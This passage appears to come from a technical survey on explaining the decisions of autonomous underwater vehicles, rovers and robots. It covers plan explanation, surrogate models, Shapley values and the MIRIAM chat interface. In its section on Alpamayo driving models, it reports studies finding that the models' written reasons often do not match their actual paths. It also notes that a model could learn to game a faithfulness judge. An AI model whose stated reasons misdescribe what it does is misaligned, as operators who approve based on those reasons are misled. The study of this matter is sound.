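A behaviour tree chooses what to do now, whereas a planner works out a series of actions in advance. When Neptune swaps survey areas between two vehicles, for example, the reason may be the travel times and battery charge expected hours later.

Krarup and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer questions about a plan by adding the user's alternative as a constraint and planning again. Suppose an operator asks why the first vehicle is surveying the southern area instead of the northern one. The system adds the rule "the first vehicle surveys the north" and runs the planner. If the original plan takes 4 hours and the new one 5 hours 10 minutes, the operator learns that the alternative would take 70 minutes longer. The operator may still choose the new plan if the delay is acceptable.

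This approach needs a working planner but no record of the planner's reasoning, so it is easier to add to existing software. Without that record, it does not show why the planner rejected the alternative, or whether the planner considered it at all. Many planners stop once they find a reasonably good plan. If the new plan took only 3 hours 40 minutes, the planner would have missed a better option, and the system should tell the operator so.

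The wording of the constraint matters too. A planner could satisfy "the first vehicle surveys the north" by sending it there for one short line and giving the rest to the second vehicle. The operator would have to notice this and ask again more precisely.

When no plan satisfies the constraint, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) finds waypoints that any successful plan would have to pass through, in order. Its example is a battery-powered rover that must collect soil at one site and rock at another before reaching its base, with mountains and craters in the way. For an AUV, a list like this would help the operator find the first point the vehicle can't reach, which is more informative than a "no plan found" message.

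Comparing two exact durations can give a false impression of certainty. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a planner whose users can change the start time, the sites to visit and the map of ice deposits. Its basic estimate for one route was 20.15 hours. In 200 simulated runs, most durations were slightly longer than that, and 99.5% of the runs met the 24-hour limit, though a few came close to it. An operator comparing two AUV plans would also want to know how likely each is to stay within its limits, because a plan that is 70 minutes slower may be less likely to run out of battery.

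### The Perseverance rover

The most heavily used system of this kind is the onboard planner on NASA's Perseverance Mars rover, which decides when to carry out the activities that scientists request. It makes a new schedule when the rover wakes up, when an activity fails or finishes early or late, and at set times. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that between October 2023 and 25 September 2025 the planner carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days and ran its scheduler 10,688 times, or about 28 times for each plan the team sent.

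In a later talk with the same title, Chien (2026) says the rover is more than 200 million miles away, so a radio signal takes about 18 minutes to reach it. Plans that last several days add much more delay. The rover collected one of its best-known rock samples on the second day of a three-day plan. Nobody on Earth can question each new schedule before the rover acts on it, so the team has to anticipate the scheduler's choices and reconstruct them later.

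*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020), written before the rover landed, describes Crosscheck, a tool that explains why a schedule leaves out an activity. Crosscheck works on schedules from Copilot, a program on Earth that uses the same core algorithm as the rover.

That algorithm places activities in order of priority and never moves one after placing it, because reconsidering earlier choices would take too long on the rover's slow processor. An activity may therefore not fit because of one placed much earlier. Crosscheck finds the cause by running the scheduler again with only the higher-priority half of the list and the missing activity. If the activity still doesn't fit, the cause is in that half; otherwise, it comes later in the list. Crosscheck keeps halving the list until it finds the earliest step after which the activity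 no longer fits. With 64 activities, this takes about six runs.

Next, Crosscheck looks for requirements that conflict. Suppose the rover has to start taking pictures between 13:00 and 14:00, but only after a drive, and the scheduler has the drive ending at 14:20. Each requirement can be met alone, but no start time meets both. Crosscheck would report this pair, and the team could widen the time window or move the drive. It checks each requirement separately, then pairs, then groups of three. There are seven types of requirement, so this takes at most 63 checks, and in realistic plans no conflict involved more than three.

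If the requirements leave some possible times, Crosscheck checks energy, peak power, heating and the rover's need for sleep. It can list what has used the most energy up to a given moment. On one example screen, the largest users are the heaters for the rover's drive system and arm, at about 232 and 162 watt-hours. A scientist wondering why an observation had disappeared might not have thought of these heaters.

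Agrawal and colleagues report positive feedback from weekly sessions with the science planners, who could usually see what to change from Crosscheck's notes alone. Some terms were unfamiliar to people without a scheduling background, and new users would need more training. The tool's own developers reported this feedback and gave no figures, but it came from the people who would later rely on the tool.

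Crosscheck explains Copilot's schedule, which can differ greatly from what the rover does. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, note that simulations on Earth use predicted temperatures and battery charge, whereas the rover responds to actual conditions. If a cold morning drains the battery, the rover may drop an activity that fitted comfortably into Copilot's schedule, and Crosscheck's analysis of that schedule would not show why.

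In 2020, Crosscheck's developers also planned to use it on records from the rover. The 2025 account mentions it only for schedules made on Earth and describes other tools for finding out what happened on Mars. One is a dashboard that uses the rover's telemetry to show how the schedule changed during the day. Another updates the original plan with the latest timings from the rover. An AUV team that ran a copy of its autonomy software ashore would face the same difficulty. The copy could explain its own decision perfectly and still decide differently from the vehicle because its data were several minutes old.

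### Beliefs, goals and plans

Some autonomy software stores its reasons more explicitly. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that keeps a list of beliefs (statements about the world that it treats as true) and a list of desires (goals). Its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing, usually with the plans it has chosen for them.

In *The “Why did you do that?” Button* (2019), Koeman, Dennis and colleagues built a prototype that answers questions from a trace of such a program. To limit the extra work for the program, the trace stores the events that change the program's state rather than the complete state at every step. The trace is still very long. In one tutorial example, it takes seven entries to record the adoption of a single goal, to hold a piece of rubble.

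The prototype uses fixed rules to pick out the entries that matter. It explains an action by finding the plan that contained it, and the choice of plan by finding the event that triggered it and the beliefs that met its conditions. A belief may date from the start of the program or come from a plan or a sensor. If the survey vehicle ran on this software, the chain of reasons would start with the vehicle turning back, then lead to the avoidance plan, the belief that an obstacle was closer than 100 metres, and finally the sonar. The user sees the first part of the chain and can click for more. For each application, the developers write a dictionary that turns the program's code into ordinary phrases.

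Koeman and colleagues tried the prototype on software that guides an uncrewed aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a path based on the wind and the level of risk allowed. The software's developers thought the explanations would be useful to expert operators, but no operators tested them, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary.

They left "why not?" questions for later. These need a fuller explanation, because an action may not have happened if an earlier step in the plan failed, and the prototype does not mention earlier steps. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) addresses these questions and considers the agent's preferences as well as its beliefs and goals. In its example, an agent fetches its own card to get coffee from the kitchen, and a full answer to "Why did you do that?" contains six factors. A contrastive question can make the answer shorter,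 since someone who asks why the agent didn't use a colleague's card probably already knows that the coffee machine needs a card.

### When the sensor is wrong

When Koeman and colleagues' chain of reasons reaches information from a sensor, it ends with the word "percept". The trace can show that the program received a reading and acted on it, but not that the reading was correct. If the echo at 85 metres came from a shoal of fish, every explanation of the survey vehicle's turn would accurately report the program's reasoning but still wrongly cite an obstacle.

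*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests one remedy, using the example of a rover that detects an obstacle on the way to one waypoint and heads for another. The system could give its reason and also show the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle, so that the operator can check it. Underwater, a sonar thumbnail could arrive soon enough for many decisions, but a simple echo sounder like Autosub2's would not provide a picture.

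If the obstacle check is a neural network that classifies sonar images, the behaviour tree would show that the network had reported an obstacle, but not why. These methods can't read the reasons inside the network, so explaining the classification would take another technique, such as fitting a simpler surrogate model.

Navigation errors are harder to spot, because they can affect everything the vehicle does without producing an odd decision. When a faulty sensor sent Autosub 3 in the wrong direction, its software may have followed its rules correctly at every step. If so, even a perfect trace would have shown the vehicle on course. To find the fault, an analyst would have needed a separate measurement of its position, for example from a ship or a beacon.

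## Reasons supplied by surrogate and language models

Tracing or rerunning a vehicle's rules requires the program that contains them, and an operator may not have it because companies that sell autonomy software have commercial reasons to keep their code private. Gavriilidis and colleagues also point out that commercial developers keep adding behaviours and states for new customers, so an explanation tool written for one version soon needs rewriting. If a neural network chooses the behaviour, reading the code doesn't help much, because the choice depends on a large number of learned weights that a reader can't interpret.

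A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate the vehicle's decisions. It learns from examples that pair the vehicle's state with the behaviour active at the time, so nobody needs access to the vehicle's software. Gavriilidis and colleagues' 2022 design used a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the vehicle's state to predict its behaviour. The inputs included battery level, velocity and exclusion zones. The researchers reported that the tree followed the main changes of behaviour in simulation, but gave no accuracy figures.

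A surrogate explains its own predictions, so its explanation applies to the vehicle only if the two choose the same behaviour for the same reasons. Fidelity, which is how often a surrogate gives the same output as the system it imitates, measures agreement on the behaviour but not on the reasons.

### Imitating Neptune

For the 2023 version, an expert from SeeByte described how the company's software picks a behaviour, and the researchers used that description to decide what to record. Their listening program read eight of the vehicle's data channels and reduced them to five features:

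- whether the vehicle has a plan ready
- its current objective
- the type of progress it reports
- whether the objective is the same as before
- whether it has found an obstacle

Each feature takes one of a few fixed values. The surrogate must use these values to identify which of six behaviours the vehicle is carrying out: wait, transit, survey, hold position, replanned transit or avoid obstacle.

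Ten simulated missions, lasting 22.5 minutes on average, produced 5,056 instances, or about one every 2.7 seconds. Many instances are therefore likely to be nearly identical to the ones just before and after them. For example, a five-minute transit would contribute over a hundred instances but contain only one decision.

The researchers trained five kinds of model and tested each on instances held back from its training.

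| Model | Accuracy in simulation | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 148 seconds |
| Decision tree | 89.8% | 25 seconds |
| Support vector machine | 88.5% | 15 seconds |
| Naive Bayes | 82.5% | 0.1 seconds |
| Nearest neighbours | 66.6% | 5 seconds |

Accuracy here is the same as fidelity, because the correct answer is whatever Neptune did. The tree and the neural network nearly tied for the highest accuracy, which suggests that both were as accurate as the five features allow. If Neptune sometimes does two different things when the five features have the same values, no model can predict both from those features. The researchers chose the tree, with at most eight levels and fifteen end points, because people can read it.

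During a mission, the system treats the features that contributed most to the surrogate's prediction as the cause of the behaviour. It stores the vessel, behaviour, cause and time as a short record, which a rule-based generator turns into an English sentence such as "Heron is taking a new route because it found an obstacle." The generator can't invent a cause, but if the recorded cause is wrong, the sentence will repeat the error just as fluently.

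When the software changes, the researchers can run new simulations and retrain the tree in under a minute. They still have to notice if a new behaviour depends on something outside the five features.

### Dividing the credit among features

The tree is simple enough for the reasons to be read straight from the questions it asked. Gavriilidis and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, because a future version might need a surrogate that people can't read. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In this case the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the surrogate's prediction for this moment and its average prediction. The value for feature i is

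φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum covers every group S that leaves out feature i, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the surrogate's expected output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is therefore what feature i adds to a group, and the first bracket averages this over every order in which the features could become known.

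The next table uses invented numbers for a surrogate with two features, at a moment when the vehicle has found an obstacle and reports that it is replanning.

| What is known | Probability of "avoid obstacle" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Obstacle found | 0.60 |
| Progress type | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Two features can be added in only two orders, so each order gets half the weight. The obstacle adds 0.50 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.60. Progress type adds 0.10 if first and 0.30 if second, so its value is 0.20. Together they account for the full rise of 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. Five features have 32 possible groups, which are still trivial to compute.

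Shapley values can mislead the operator when features overlap. Suppose two features always changed together in the training missions, so that knowing either one raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90 and also knowing the other adds nothing. Each feature then has a Shapley value of 0.40, even if Neptune uses only one of them. In that case, the explanation gives the operator two causes when there was only one. "Current objective" and "same objective" could easily overlap in this way.

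A Shapley value also doesn't show what the vehicle would have done in a different situation. The obstacle's value of 0.60 doesn't mean the vehicle would have kept its course without one. To check, the operator would change the feature to "no obstacle" and run the surrogate again, which Gavriilidis and colleagues intended their system to allow. The result would still be the surrogate's prediction, so it would be most reliable for states that resemble those in the training missions.

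### From simulation to the Charles River

The researchers then tested the tree on 1,331 instances from a trial on the Charles River in Boston. Two uncrewed surface vehicles shared a survey. Heron carried out the objectives, while Philos looked for and reported obstacles. The tree identified the behaviour correctly 99% of the time. In its errors, about 13, it confused survey and transit.

A surrogate would normally do worse on real vehicles than in the simulator where it was trained. The rise from 90% in simulation to 99% in the trial doesn't show that the tree works better on the water, because the trial was easier in one respect. For practical reasons, the vehicles never used the hold-position behaviour, which the tree had confused with several others in simulation. Both vehicles also stayed on the surface, so the trial did not test how a surrogate performs when the acoustic messages it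 depends on are late or missing.

Overall accuracy also gives most weight to whatever the vehicle does for longest. If a vehicle surveys for 20 minutes and avoids an obstacle for 20 seconds, a surrogate that misses the avoidance can still be 98% accurate. Operators are most likely to ask about those 20 seconds, so they would need the accuracy for each behaviour and around each change of behaviour.

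In one simulated mission, the vehicle had started its survey, but the progress feature still had a value from an earlier stage. The tree therefore predicted the wrong behaviour, and the sentence generator explained that behaviour instead of the real one. The researchers suspect that Neptune uses an internal state missing from their five features. They also suspect this is why the tree confused survey with transit on the river.

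The system could catch some of these mistakes by comparing each prediction with Neptune's actual behaviour and withholding the explanation when they differ. This would work only if the behaviour data used to label the training set is also available during a mission. The check would miss a correctly predicted behaviour explained by the wrong cause. The results give some reason to worry about this, because at three moments in one mission the tree's tests and the Shapley values pointed to different features.

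| Moment | Features the tree used | Features with notable Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to the launch point | Progress type, current objective, same objective | Mainly current objective |
| Survey under way, predicted wrongly | Progress type, current objective, same objective | Current objective |
| Survey under way, predicted correctly | Progress type | Progress type, current objective, same objective |

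These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tree's questions are the steps it took to reach a prediction, while a Shapley value measures how far a feature moved the prediction from its average. But an operator who reads "because" can't tell which was meant. In the wrongly predicted case, the Shapley values also omitted progress type, the feature that the researchers blame for the error, so an engineer who relied on them would have investigated the wrong features.

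Nobody yet knows whether the sentences help operators. Gavriilidis and colleagues did only an informal evaluation and left a formal user study for later.

### Language models that answer from records

A sentence generator can handle only the questions its designers anticipated, whereas a large language model can respond to almost any question and reword its answer on request. The model's general training doesn't cover what a particular vehicle did on a given mission, so designers put information about the mission into the prompt.

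A language model's prompt can include the mission log, but a long mission can produce far more text than the model can take in. Retrieval-augmented generation deals with this by searching the log for entries relevant to the question and giving the model only those. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) cites systems that do this for robot logs, including one that adds a model able to interpret images.

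Retrieval gives the model real entries, but the model still has to connect them. In the Monterey Bay log, for example, a search for the cause of the abort would probably also return the entry about the missing drop weight, and a language model could easily write that the vehicle aborted because it had lost its weight. An engineer who checked the answer would find both entries as cited, which would make the unsupported causal claim harder to spot.

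A language model has to infer less when its prompt contains a structure instead of loose entries. LeMasurier and colleagues, for example, put a robot's behaviour tree into the prompt. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method closer to a surrogate. It derives a decision path for an action from observations of the agent's states and actions, then has a language model put the path into words. These explanations contained significantly fewer hallucinations (invented details) than explanations based on other representations of the behaviour. Laypeople found them as helpful as a human expert's explanations for predicting what the agent would do next.

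The tree that imitates Neptune could supply decision paths of this kind, and Gavriilidis and colleagues name large language models as a next step for their system. The language model would then add its errors to the surrogate's. If the surrogate gave the right cause 90% of the time and the language model reported it correctly 95% of the time, the operator would receive the right cause about 86% of the time, assuming independent errors.

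Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues give the language model an even smaller role. They store the robot's experience in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Their robot works with a person to inspect cases for computer drives. For each run, the system records the cost, the duration and the number of tasks. It then applies logical rules to infer, for example, that one plan had a higher cost than another. A program assembles these conclusions into an accurate but long-winded account, which a language model then rewrites.

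The system also labels each run as typical or atypical. For each property, it sorts the values from all the runs and finds the narrowest interval that contains a chosen share of them. Suppose ten AUV surveys took 50, 52, 53, 54, 55, 55, 57, 58, 70 and 95 minutes, and the chosen share is 80%. The narrowest interval containing eight of them runs from 50 to 58 minutes, so the 70-minute and 95-minute surveys are atypical. This would let an AUV operator ask whether a slow survey was unusual, which is often more useful than knowing its duration alone.

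A run counts as typical only if all its properties are typical, which could produce too many warnings. If the share of runs counted as typical on each property is 80%, and there are three unrelated properties, only about half of all runs would qualify. In practice, runs with more tasks also tend to take longer, so more would qualify, but designers would need to choose the share carefully.

In a laboratory test, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues found that the rewritten explanations were shorter and easier to read than the originals and stayed close to them in meaning. Their scores for length, readability and semantic similarity do not measure how many statements are false. A rewrite that reversed the meaning of "the first plan took longer than the second" would use nearly the same words and could still receive a high similarity score.

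Love and colleagues counted errors and found that the small language models they tested often missed the real cause. A similarity score cannot establish a stronger model's error rate.

### How a driving model learns to give reasons

In all of these designs, the explanation comes from something added to the vehicle's software. Some driving models instead write a reason as part of choosing what to do. These vision-language-action models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, take in camera images and text and produce both text and a movement. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* claims that Alpamayo's written reasons make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation".

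NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first member of the family, now called Alpamayo 1. A language model receives the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because of speed bumps ahead. A separate network, the action expert, then starts with random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of acceleration and steering curvature, which define the car's path for about the next six seconds. Because the text comes before the path, the stated reason could be part of what causes the action, unlike an explanation that a surrogate writes afterwards.

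NVIDIA used examples from recorded drives to train the model to write reasons. For a sudden manoeuvre, the annotator starts from a moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour, watches the preceding two seconds, and lists whatever might affect the decision. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, chooses at most one speed decision and one steering decision from fixed lists, and writes a sentence linking them to the causes. This order stops the annotator from citing something that had not yet happened. Humans verified about a tenth of the examples, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure.

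These training sentences are themselves post-hoc explanations. The annotator usually has to infer why the driver slowed down, and may cite a pedestrian when the driver was reacting to a traffic light. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 both to produce the automatic labels and to grade them. It reduced the risk of having a model grade its own labels by breaking the grading into true-or-false questions and comparing the results with human judgements, which agreed 92% of the time. However, two observers can agree on a plausible cause that the driver never considered.

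The model first learns to imitate the sentences and the recorded paths. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own attempts in three ways. Another language model rates the reason from 0 to 5 against the reference sentence. A set of rules checks whether the speed and steering described in the text match the path, and gives 1 if both match and 0 otherwise. The third score penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the recorded path. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, reinforcement learning improved the quality of the reasons by 45% and their consistency with the path by 37%.

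The consistency score rewards agreement between the model's text and the car's path, but the model can learn to produce that agreement either by following its text or by writing text that describes the path it would have taken anyway. In the second case, the text would still help an operator predict what the car will do, but the cause it gives might not have influenced the car.

### Whether the path depends on the text

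Alpamayo's design allows it to choose a path that doesn't follow from its written reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) says that the action expert draws on everything the language model has stored, including the images and recent motion as well as the written reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, warns that in designs where the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text, the text may only explain the action after the fact.

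Training on reasons improves the driving. In difficult scenarios, an NVIDIA model trained on paths alone predicted paths that averaged 0.99 metres from the recorded path, taking the best of six predictions. Training on both reasons and paths reduced this to 0.87 metres. But the model might drive better because learning to predict reasons taught it to detect pedestrians and traffic lights, in which case it would not need to use its stated reasons while driving.

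In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", without changing the images. The points on the model's path moved an average of 0.64 metres more than they did after a harmless rewording. Blanking the cameras moved them by 3.28 metres. By this measure, the text has about a fifth as much influence as the images.

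A weak influence from the text is partly desirable. If a truck is blocking the left of the lane and the text is an instruction to go left, a safe model should rely on the cameras. But when the text has little influence, an operator can't take it as the reason for the movement.

In a simpler and more damaging comparison, Manalu and colleagues took the unedited outputs that stated a move to the left or right and checked whether the path ended on that side. The path matched the stated direction in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo 1, about the rate expected by chance. For AutoVLA, a driving model with a different design, it matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another.

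The path's endpoint is a crude test of a small manoeuvre, because a car that nudges right on a road that bends left can still finish to the left. But bends should partly cancel out over 155 scenes, and the median endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by only a centimetre. AutoVLA also shows that a model's path can match its text without depending much on that text. Replacing the text with meaningless characters changed the path more than reversing the stated decision did.

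Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, responded more consistently to changes in the meaning of its text than the released Alpamayo 1, which was not. NVIDIA also lists a newer language model inside Alpamayo 1.5, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible, although Manalu and colleagues treat the training as the only difference. The newer model was no better at going the way it had stated.

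Greater size has not solved the problem either. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters, compared with 10 billion for its predecessors. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on rare events such as accidents and road closures. Alpamayo 2 planned better paths than any other model in the study, but its path matched all the actions in its text in only 14% of scenarios, compared with 16% for Alpamayo 1.5.

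Those figures overstate the problem, because the measure compares four steering and acceleration actions and a single mismatch counts as a failure. On average, 56% of Alpamayo 2's stated actions matched its path. If each of the four matched independently at that rate, all four would match about 10% of the time. Even so, an operator who relied on one stated action would be wrong nearly half the time.

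Wagner and colleagues also found that when the text and the path disagreed, the text usually described the better action. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the car will do the sensible thing. For example, an operator might read that the car will slow down for a closed lane, approve, and look away while the car keeps its speed.

NVIDIA says that developers can use Alpamayo to train smaller models that run in the car. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, Alpamayo 2 Super can also label new recordings with reasons. If it habitually gives mistaken reasons, the smaller models could learn the same habit from their training data.

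Developers are trying to make a driving model's text match its path more closely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes further training on about 100,000 driving scenarios, with equal rewards for an accurate path, the required format and faithfulness, which another trained model judges. The result depends on how good that judge is, since the driving model may learn to score well without becoming more faithful.

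Software can also compare the text with the path while the vehicle is moving, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes for cars. This is difficult because the text describes a movement relative to the scene ("pass the truck on the left"), while the path is a list of coordinates. The comparison would still be worthwhile for an AUV, because the operator may have no sonar image to check the text against. The vehicle has both the text and the path on board, so it could compare them and add a single bit to the message to warn the operator when they don't match.

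## Asking questions during a mission

Until the vehicle returns, any explanation the operator gets has to come from data the vehicle has already sent. MIRIAM, the chat software that Heriot-Watt University and SeeByte tested in the Scottish loch, uses this data to answer questions in a window beside SeeByte's map display, SeeTrack. Sample questions in the MIRIAM project's *About MIRIAM* include "What is the battery level?" and "Why is the vehicle not surveying Area1?" MIRIAM can look up the battery level in a database. The database doesn't include the reason the vehicle isn't surveying Area1, so MIRIAM has to infer it using a model that researchers built from an expert's comments.

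### From question to reply

MIRIAM (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017) stores data from three sources in its database: the mission plan, the vehicle status that Neptune makes available to other programs, and reports from REGIME, an earlier mission-reporting system. The 2017 demonstration used a video of a simulated mission, with no vehicle connected.

Suppose an operator types "What is the battery level of vehicle0?" and then "What about vehicle1?" In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb and colleagues describe three components that handle each question:

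- The parser uses rules to turn the operator's words into a formal request. It recognises the names in the current mission plan, so nobody has to program them in, and it can work out that the second question is also about battery level.
- The interaction manager chooses a dialogue act, a type of conversational move such as giving information, asking for clarification or raising an alert. If the act needs data, the manager queries the database.
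- The sentence generator puts the result into a template, such as "The battery level is 62 percent".

The parser fails when it has no rule for the operator's wording. In a test with 16 employees of the company that makes SeeTrack, MIRIAM answered 78.8% of questions appropriately, or 86.4% excluding misspelled questions and questions on subjects it did not cover. One participant said it can be hard to think of another way to phrase a question, and an operator deciding whether to abort has little time to try.

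Fixed templates make the replies repetitive, but according to Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, customers in the military and the energy sector preferred this to the variable wording that statistical text generators produce. These users already work with a set vocabulary and standard operating procedures, and MIRIAM's funders required its language to conform to them. Fixed templates also have practical advantages. Engineers can check every template before a mission, and operators on different shifts learn to read the same sentence in the same way. If the wording changes only when the facts change, operators can also infer from a new sentence that something has happened.

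### An expert's comments as a decision tree

To supply reasons, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had an expert watch videos of missions in SeeTrack and explain aloud why the vehicles behaved as they did. They turned these comments into a decision tree whose upper layer holds general reasons for a behaviour, for example that a vehicle is rising to take a GPS fix. The end points add detail, for example that the vehicle takes the fix at the start of a survey and that this improves data quality.

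When an operator asks a "why" question, the software compares the tree with the mission's current status and history. It keeps the reasons that fit, gives each one a confidence value and uses a template to put them into words.

MIRIAM can also use the tree to answer some "why not" questions, which methods that only trace a program's steps can't answer. The expert has already described the constraints on the vehicle, such as a leg on which it may not take GPS fixes, and MIRIAM finds the one that applies without rerunning the decision. It can't give a constraint that the expert never mentioned.

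This approach needs no access to the autonomy software's code, so it could also describe a vehicle that a neural network controls. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues predict that the explanations will fit the way operators already think, because the expert belongs to the same group as the operators. But an expert watching a map may also share the operators' blind spots, particularly about decisions that leave no visible sign.

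An answer from this tree is an inference about the vehicle, like one an experienced colleague might make from the same screen, not a report of what Neptune computed. If Neptune brought the vehicle up for a reason missing from the tree, MIRIAM could still give a plausible but wrong reason. The evaluation measured how people responded to the explanations, not how often the explanations matched Neptune's actual reasons. A new release of Neptune could also make the tree out of date without producing an error message.

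### "Why is the vehicle spiralling up?"

In the spiralling scenario, MIRIAM first gives both possible reasons, a GPS fix and a move to transit depth, with medium confidence. It then announces that the vehicle has reached the survey area. When the operator asks again, it gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence.

"High" confidence means above 80%, "medium" means 40% to 80%, and "low" means below 40%. The researchers chose these bands with the expert, but they give no formula for the confidence value. If the reasons exclude one another, two can be medium at once, but only one can be high.

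An earlier version of the dialogue expressed certainty through its wording, as a weather forecast might use "likely". Informal feedback suggested that such words could reduce users' confidence in the system, so the later dialogue instead puts a label such as "medium confidence" after each reason. But users should have less confidence in a reason that has only an even chance of being correct, so a designer shouldn't choose the wording that inspires the most confidence.

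Bayes' rule shows how a new report could move a reason from medium to high:

P(reason | report) = P(reason) × P(report | reason) / P(report)

P(report) is the sum of the numerator over all possible reasons. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the two possible reasons, a GPS fix before the survey and ongoing transit, each start at 50%. A vehicle taking a fix has a 90% chance of soon reporting that it has reached the survey area, while a vehicle still in transit has a 10% chance. Once the report arrives, the probability of a GPS fix is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

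That calculation assumes that nothing is wrong with the vehicle. Suppose the operator also allows for a 15% chance of a fault, such as a jammed fin, and a faulty vehicle has a 50% chance of sending the same report.

| Possible reason | Before the report | Chance of the report if this is the reason | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS fix before the survey | 42.5% | 90% | 76.5% |
| Move to safe transit depth | 42.5% | 10% | 8.5% |
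| Fault | 15% | 50% | 15% |

The GPS fix now stays in the medium band. The report has helped the operator choose between two harmless reasons, but the chance of a fault is still 15%, so the report doesn't help an operator worried about losing the vehicle decide whether to abort. A report that the vehicle had taken its fix and returned to its planned depth would be more useful, because a vehicle with a jammed fin would be unlikely to send it.

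MIRIAM announces faults separately, so not receiving a fault alert is some evidence that the vehicle is healthy. This evidence is weaker underwater, where an alert may not arrive or the vehicle may not detect the fault.

In another scenario from the same study, the most likely reason changes between the first answer and the second, as is normal when new evidence arrives. If the first answer had given only one reason, the second would seem to contradict it, so the interface should show every plausible reason until the evidence favours one.

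### What happened in the loch

The 2018 trials were MIRIAM's first with a real vehicle. Over the six days, Robb and colleagues got the acoustic modem working on the AUV, then installed the relay software on the surface craft, and finally added MIRIAM.

MIRIAM's code for finding vehicles assumed constant WiFi, so it still needed a way to handle an AUV that disappears and comes back.

The mismatch in message formats, which affected the vehicle's GPS location, was harder to spot. MIRIAM still relayed the mission plan and objectives correctly, and a template uses the same words for a wrong position as for a correct one. Robb and colleagues suggest placing adaptable software between the vehicle and the chat to identify the right fields in incoming data.

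The operator could use the chat to ask questions but not to give commands, and had to use SeeTrack to start or abort the mission. This was sensible for a prototype, since a misunderstood command could send the vehicle to the wrong place, while a misunderstood question usually wastes a few seconds.

Helen Hastie, one of MIRIAM's developers, told Offshore Technology that operators could also use later versions to start a robot moving, direct its activities and request an inspection image. The earlier version failed on about one in seven of the correctly spelled questions within its scope. A command interface with a similar error rate would need to show the operator how it had interpreted each order and wait for confirmation.

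The trials showed that the chat, the relay and the vehicle could work together, but they are weaker evidence about explanations. The mission was simple. Robb and colleagues report questions about the vehicle's status and progress during the live survey, but no "why" question. They also don't report how many of the answers were correct.

### On board or ashore

MIRIAM generates its explanations ashore, so an operator can ask any number of questions without using the acoustic link, but the answers can draw only on data that has reached shore. A program on the vehicle could use all the sensor readings and the autonomy software's internal state, but it would use battery power and have to send its answers over the link.

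Battery use matters most if the program is a language model. *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) says that even a small one can more than double the idle power of an economical AUV, which is the power it uses for everything except propulsion. If propulsion and idle power were equal, doubling idle power would raise the total by half and cut a 12-hour mission to 8 hours.

The paper's design saves power by calling the language model only after the vehicle detects an anomaly. This suits its purpose of recovering from faults, but it would not help an operator puzzled by a valid manoeuvre. For example, the vehicle would not detect an anomaly when it takes a GPS fix, even if the manoeuvre looks strange on the map.

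Running the model off the vehicle saves the vehicle's power but makes the system depend on its communication link. *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) criticises several systems that accept commands in ordinary language, including OceanChat and Word2Wave, because they mostly rely on a constant connection to a remote model.

*A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026), by Celi, Zacchini and Ferri of NATO's maritime research centre, suggests using language models ashore to help people interpret live data and recovered logs. A model on board the vehicle would help select the most useful information to transmit.

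Selecting data in this way could make good use of a slow link, but the operator can't ask about something the model left out. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), a survey of systems that transmit meaning instead of raw data, warns that a mission may fail if a model suppresses a relevant observation. As a precaution, the vehicle could send a fixed status report regardless of what the model selects.

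Another arrangement needs less computing power on the vehicle because no language model runs there. The autonomy software records its reason for a decision as a number, and a program on shore turns the number into a sentence.

### A reason in eight bytes

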